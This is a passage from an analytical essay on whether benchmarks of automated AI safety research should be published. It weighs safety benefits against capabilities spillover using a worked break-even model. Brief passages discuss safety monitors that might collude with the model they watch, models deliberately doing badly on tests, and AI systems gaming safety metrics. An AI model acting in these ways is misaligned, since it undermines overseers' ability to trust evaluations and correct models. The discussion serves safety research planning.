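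On present evidence, caution probably explains a small part of the difference. It may have delayed or prevented a few tests of tasks that are easy to score. The best-supported explanation for the lack of tests of research judgement is that it is hard to grade. Weak demand and scarce expert time probably account for much of the rest of the difference.

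## When the benefit of publishing exceeds the risk

A team that has built a benchmark of automated safety research has to weigh how safety researchers, companies and governments would use the results against how capabilities developers would use the tasks. If the results would change nobody's decisions, publishing has no benefit to outweigh the risk of speeding up capabilities.

### Decisions that a measure would inform

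One decision that benchmark scores can inform is when to hand safety work to agents. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn expects agents to take over much of the technical work on evaluations and monitoring before they can help much with threat modelling (working out how an AI system could cause harm). The forum post *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* suggests scheduling safety research around such forecasts and perhaps postponing projects that need a lot of engineering. Suppose a project would take people twelve months, and agents will be able to do it in one month, starting eight months from now. A team that waits for the agents finishes three months sooner than one that starts now. But if agents aren't ready for another 20 months, the team that waits finishes nine months later. The team needs scores from several generations of agents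 on similar work to tell which case is more likely.

Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating the alignment research that people can check with experiments or formal methods. He wants to do a great deal of that research first and use the results to help automate the rest safely. A test that scored each kind of research separately would help people judge when agents are ready to take it on.

Companies also have to divide computing power between safety and capabilities. Hobbhahn asks what safety method could turn $1 billion of computing power into a predictable increase in safety. He suggests testing this with small organisations, each trying to automate one safety idea. In his example, a $2.5 million grant covers $1 million for staff, $1.1 million for experiments and $400,000 for a series of runs, each costing twice as much as the one before, up to $200,000. If the results keep improving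 predictably as spending doubles, the funder pays for larger runs. If not, the organisation closes or tries again. This only works with a score that remains valid after heavy optimisation.

A measure could also show whether safety is keeping pace with capabilities. Chan and colleagues, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, want companies to use such data when deciding whether to invest more in safety research and oversight, and governments to use it when setting reporting rules or minimum levels of human involvement. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that these metrics don't specify the level at which automation becomes too risky. Comparing safety with capabilities avoids part of this problem, because a company can see that a gap is growing without knowing what either score means on its own. Someone still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable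 and what to do if it grows larger. The same paper mentions one possible response from recent proposals for pacing AI development, which is to cap the computing power used for capabilities research.

Finally, detailed results can show which tools to build. If agents run interpretability experiments well but misread the measurements, a tool that checks their interpretations would help more than a better coding assistant. Developers can also use a benchmark to improve the models. Baig and colleagues regard this as the most immediate use of TASTE, their benchmark of judgement about safety proposals. They intend it as a held-out check on training methods meant to improve that judgement.

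Published scores are mostly enough to decide when to hand work over to AI and to judge whether safety research is keeping pace with capabilities. People who build tools usually need the tasks or the logs too, which a capabilities developer would also want.

### Hobbhahn's case for preparing early

Hobbhahn distinguishes pipeline automation, in which AI carries out a procedure that people designed, from research automation, in which it also comes up with ideas. In April 2025, he thought many safety pipelines were ready to automate. He doubted that models at the time could automate research, but wanted people to prepare for models that could.

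His main example is a monitor, a model that watches another model for bad behaviour. Before a new model arrives, a safety team prepares tests of whether it would collude with the system it is meant to watch, and a way to detect whether it is deliberately doing badly on tests. The team also automates procedures such as red-teaming. If the model passes, the team uses it in those procedures, and safety improves at once instead of months later.

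Hobbhahn expects AI systems as good as top human researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He only wants a head start of a few months or years, so that each generation of AI can help make the next one safer. He thinks a period of three months to three years could largely determine whether AI turns out well or badly, and that some necessary changes will be slow however clever the AI is. Improving physical security, changing a company's habits, or getting it to agree to use scarce computing power for safety can each take years.

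Anthropic has since tried something close to this, with a weaker model working on a stronger one. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. The result is encouraging, but it depends on measures of alignment that people had already built, and Anthropic admits these are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use.

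Metrics are the part of Hobbhahn's plan that most resembles a public benchmark. He expects that human researchers will have to choose among thousands of proposals from automated researchers, with little time to understand each one, and that some of the AI systems may try to game the metric. One commenter on his post proposed paying people to find ways to raise a score without improving safety, and having different laboratories reimplement each metric. Both ideas require giving outsiders access to the test, which is a reason to publish it early, while flaws in the metric are still easy to fix.

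Hobbhahn also guesses that most AI developers already have pipelines like this for capabilities, such as one that turns each new model into a smaller, cheaper version. If so, a public safety test would help safety teams, who lack one, more than it would help capabilities teams.

### A break-even model

A simple model can show how much spillover would cancel the benefit. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

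Let T be the number of years until AI is dangerously capable, and S the number of years of safety work still needed to handle it. Publishing a test speeds up capabilities research by a fraction c and safety research by a fraction s. Then:

margin = T / (1 + c) − S / (1 + s)

A positive margin means the safety work is finished before dangerous AI arrives. Suppose dangerous AI is five years away (T = 5) and the safety work will take six (S = 6), so without the test the margin is −1. If publishing makes safety research 10 per cent faster, the work takes 6 / 1.10, or about 5.45 years. If it also makes capabilities research 2 per cent faster (c), dangerous AI arrives after 5 / 1.02, or about 4.90 years. The margin is then about −0.55, so safety is still late, but by over five months less. If publishing instead makes capabilities research 15 per cent faster, the margin is about −1.11, and it would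 have been better not to publish.

Publishing breaks even when the margin stays at −1:

5 / (1 + c) = 5.45 − 1, which gives c ≈ 12 per cent

For small effects, a simpler rule is that publishing helps if s × S is greater than c × T, or equivalently if c/s is less than S/T, which is 1.2 here. The ratio of the two effects therefore determines whether publishing helps, and their size affects only how much. With an s of 1 per cent and a c of 0.2 per cent, publishing would still help, but it would gain only about 18 days.

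Oddly, the rule allows more spillover the closer dangerous AI is. With S at 6 years and s at 10 per cent, the break-even value of c is about 6 per cent if T is 10 years and 22 per cent if T is 3, because the same percentage speed-up removes less time from a shorter period. But with T at 3, safety would be more than two years late even without spillover, and it isn't clear how much being slightly less late would help.

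The original example has the same problem. If all that matters is finishing in time, a test that moves the margin from −1 to −0.55 years achieves nothing. If c is 2 per cent, s would have to be about 22 per cent to bring the margin to zero. However, nobody knows T or S precisely, and under that much uncertainty a gain of a few months can be worth having. If the true margin is normally distributed around the estimate with a standard deviation of three years, the chance of finishing in time rises from 37 to 43 per cent when c is 2 per cent, and falls to 36 per cent when c is 15 per cent.

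### Who already has a test, and who can use the results

The values of c and s depend on what people already have and what they can do with the test. The table starts from the bad case, in which a full release has a c of 15 per cent, and changes one circumstance at a time. The last column compares each margin with −1.00, the margin without the test.

| Circumstance | s | c | Margin (years) | Change |
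|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10% | 15% | −1.11 | −0.11 |
| Laboratories already have an equivalent test | 10% | 3% | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| Only laboratories can act on the results | 2% | 15% | −1.53 | −0.53 |
| Private tasks, public scores | 6% | 4% | −0.85 | +0.15 |
| Only a few safety teams have the test and the scores | 3% | 1% | −0.87 | +0.13 |

If the laboratories already have an equivalent test, publishing mainly helps everyone else, and the answer changes from no to yes. In reality, s would also shrink somewhat, because the laboratories' own safety teams would learn less from the published test.

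The worst case is a test that only the AI labs can act on. Commenters on Hobbhahn's post disagreed about how realistic this is. One thought that automating safety research takes leading models and so much computing power that people who want to work on it might do better to join a company. Another replied that outsiders get access to new models early enough but lacked the software to use them, which could take more than two years to build. If the second commenter was right, a public test would help more if it came with working tools.

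Keeping the test private reduces both numbers, so secrecy helps only if it reduces c by a larger proportion. In the table it does, and both private options do better than a full release. But if c were only 2 per cent for a full release, publishing would gain 0.45 years, more than either private option could gain even if secrecy reduced c to zero.

### What evidence there is about s and c

We know of no published estimate of s or c. Evidence about how well agents do research is growing, but s and c describe the effects of publishing a test.

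For s, the distinction is easy to miss. The Anthropic experiments show that agents can do some safety work quickly and cheaply, and the agents would be just as good if nobody had published a benchmark. A test speeds up research only to the extent that people act differently because of it. If a fraction f of all safety work goes k times faster as a result, then:

s = 1 / (1 − f + f/k) − 1

If f is 10 per cent and k is 10, s is about 10 per cent, the value used in the example. To reach that value, the benchmark would have to lead people to give agents a tenth of all safety work that they would otherwise have done themselves, and agents would have to do it ten times as fast. Even if agents took no time at all, f would have to be at least 9 per cent. That is a lot to expect from one benchmark, so the true s is probably much lower.

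A guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests how much there is to gain. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes him as imagining, "quite optimistically", one year in which AI makes work three times faster and another in which it makes work ten times faster. He thinks half the benefit might be lost to delays in adopting the systems, the cost of using them safely, and the difficulty of speeding up safety work in particular. That would leave about six extra years' worth of progress, with about as much lost. If better preparation recovered a tenth of the loss, safety would gain roughly 0.6 years of work, about what an s of 10 per cent saves in the model, though a test would be only one part of that preparation.

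It is just as hard to believe that a single test has a c of 12 per cent, which would bring dangerous AI forward by more than six months. The saving on training tasks estimated earlier was less than 0.04 per cent of what one company had reportedly considered spending on them in a year. This isn't an upper limit on c, because a good test can be worth more than the money it saves. Some benchmark builders do hope for an effect. Cognition, which makes AI coding agents, said it was opening its FrontierCode test to all model developers in the hope of helping them "push the frontier even further" (quoted in Import AI, 2026). But a company introducing its own benchmark is likely to expect it to matter, so this hope is weak evidence of a large effect.

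For the largest developers, c is probably small because they already track their own agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) both draw on internal evidence.

This evidence doesn't measure c, however. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays shows how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Staff surveys have problems too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews one of Anthropic's risk reports, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also criticises the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating it fully. A 2026 statement reproduced in Import AI, signed by chief scientists and cofounders of Anthropic, Google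 and OpenAI, among others, says it is hard to predict how much automating AI research will accelerate progress.

Because the ratio of safety gains to capabilities gains matters most, it would help to know which kind of research automation has helped more so far. Cirstea argues in a forum post that published results are already stronger for automated safety research than for automated capabilities research. He cites the experiment on supervising stronger models and a project in which agents discovered new ways to attack language models. These results count against the common assumption that safety will lag. But companies have commercial reasons to keep their best capabilities results secret, so the published record probably overstates how far ahead safety is.

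The ratio also depends on how a test helps. Suppose 500 people work on safety and 5,000 on capabilities, and that guides and tools based on the test save each field 50 researcher-years a year. Safety then speeds up by about 10 per cent and capabilities by about 1 per cent. If developers instead use the test to build a better research agent that makes everyone 5 per cent faster, c and s are both 5 per cent and the margin moves only from −1 to −0.95. If the company that builds the agent uses it first for capabilities, c will be higher than s for a while. The results on transfer between benchmarks show that such general gains are possible, but not how large they would be outside a benchmark.

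### What the model leaves out

A poor test can do harm even if it doesn't speed up AI capabilities. Soares feared that tests would give a false sense of security, which would make S larger in the model. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the test misleads people into giving agents work they do badly, and that redoing the work takes two years. The expected loss is half a year, which is more than the 0.45 years gained in the favourable case. It would be worse if nobody noticed the mistakes, because people would then believe the safety work was finished. Anthropic acknowledges that some alignment failures may be too rare or too recent to have a benchmark. High scores on benchmarks for well-known failures could make people overconfident about the failures that have none.

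In the model, both speed-ups also start immediately and last for years. If capabilities developers use the test straight away but safety researchers need two years to build tools around it, the 10 per cent speed-up applies to only four of the six years of safety work. The break-even value of c then falls from about 12 to about 8 per cent. Tests also go out of date. In 2024, AI systems reproduced about 20 per cent of the results in CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can rerun published research. Anthropic reports that they had saturated it fifteen months later. If a test affects both kinds of research for only one year, with an s of 10 per cent and a c of 2 per cent, publishing gains about one month instead of more than five.

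Measurement could also slow capabilities down. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development so that alignment research and society can catch up. If evidence that safety was falling behind led to a six-month pause in capabilities work, T would rise by half a year, about as much as an s of 10 per cent saves. But a bad score might not lead to a pause, and people might use a good score to argue against one.

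S can also differ between empirical and theoretical work. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post warned that automating empirical alignment research without its theoretical and philosophical foundations would probably set off recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep improving themselves, with no framework that would hold up for superintelligence. The commenter thought automated interpretability was especially likely to cause this. If half of the six years is theoretical work that the test doesn't speed up, and people do the two halves one after the other, the break-even value of c is about 6 per cent. If different people do them at the same time and theory takes longer, faster empirical work doesn't shorten the total time, so any spillover makes publishing a mistake.

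Another commenter had written a proposal for a start-up related to Hobbhahn's plans and had not made it public "due to dual-use concerns", but offered details to readers who asked. This is one example of such concerns deterring publication, although the proposal was for a company rather than a benchmark.

The model isn't useful to people who think any acceleration of capabilities is unacceptable and would publish only if c were zero, because it assumes that a month of safety work saved can offset a month lost to faster capabilities. They might reject that tradeoff because the people put at risk never agreed to it, or because they think S is so large that saving a few months of safety work is worthless while every month of delay still matters.
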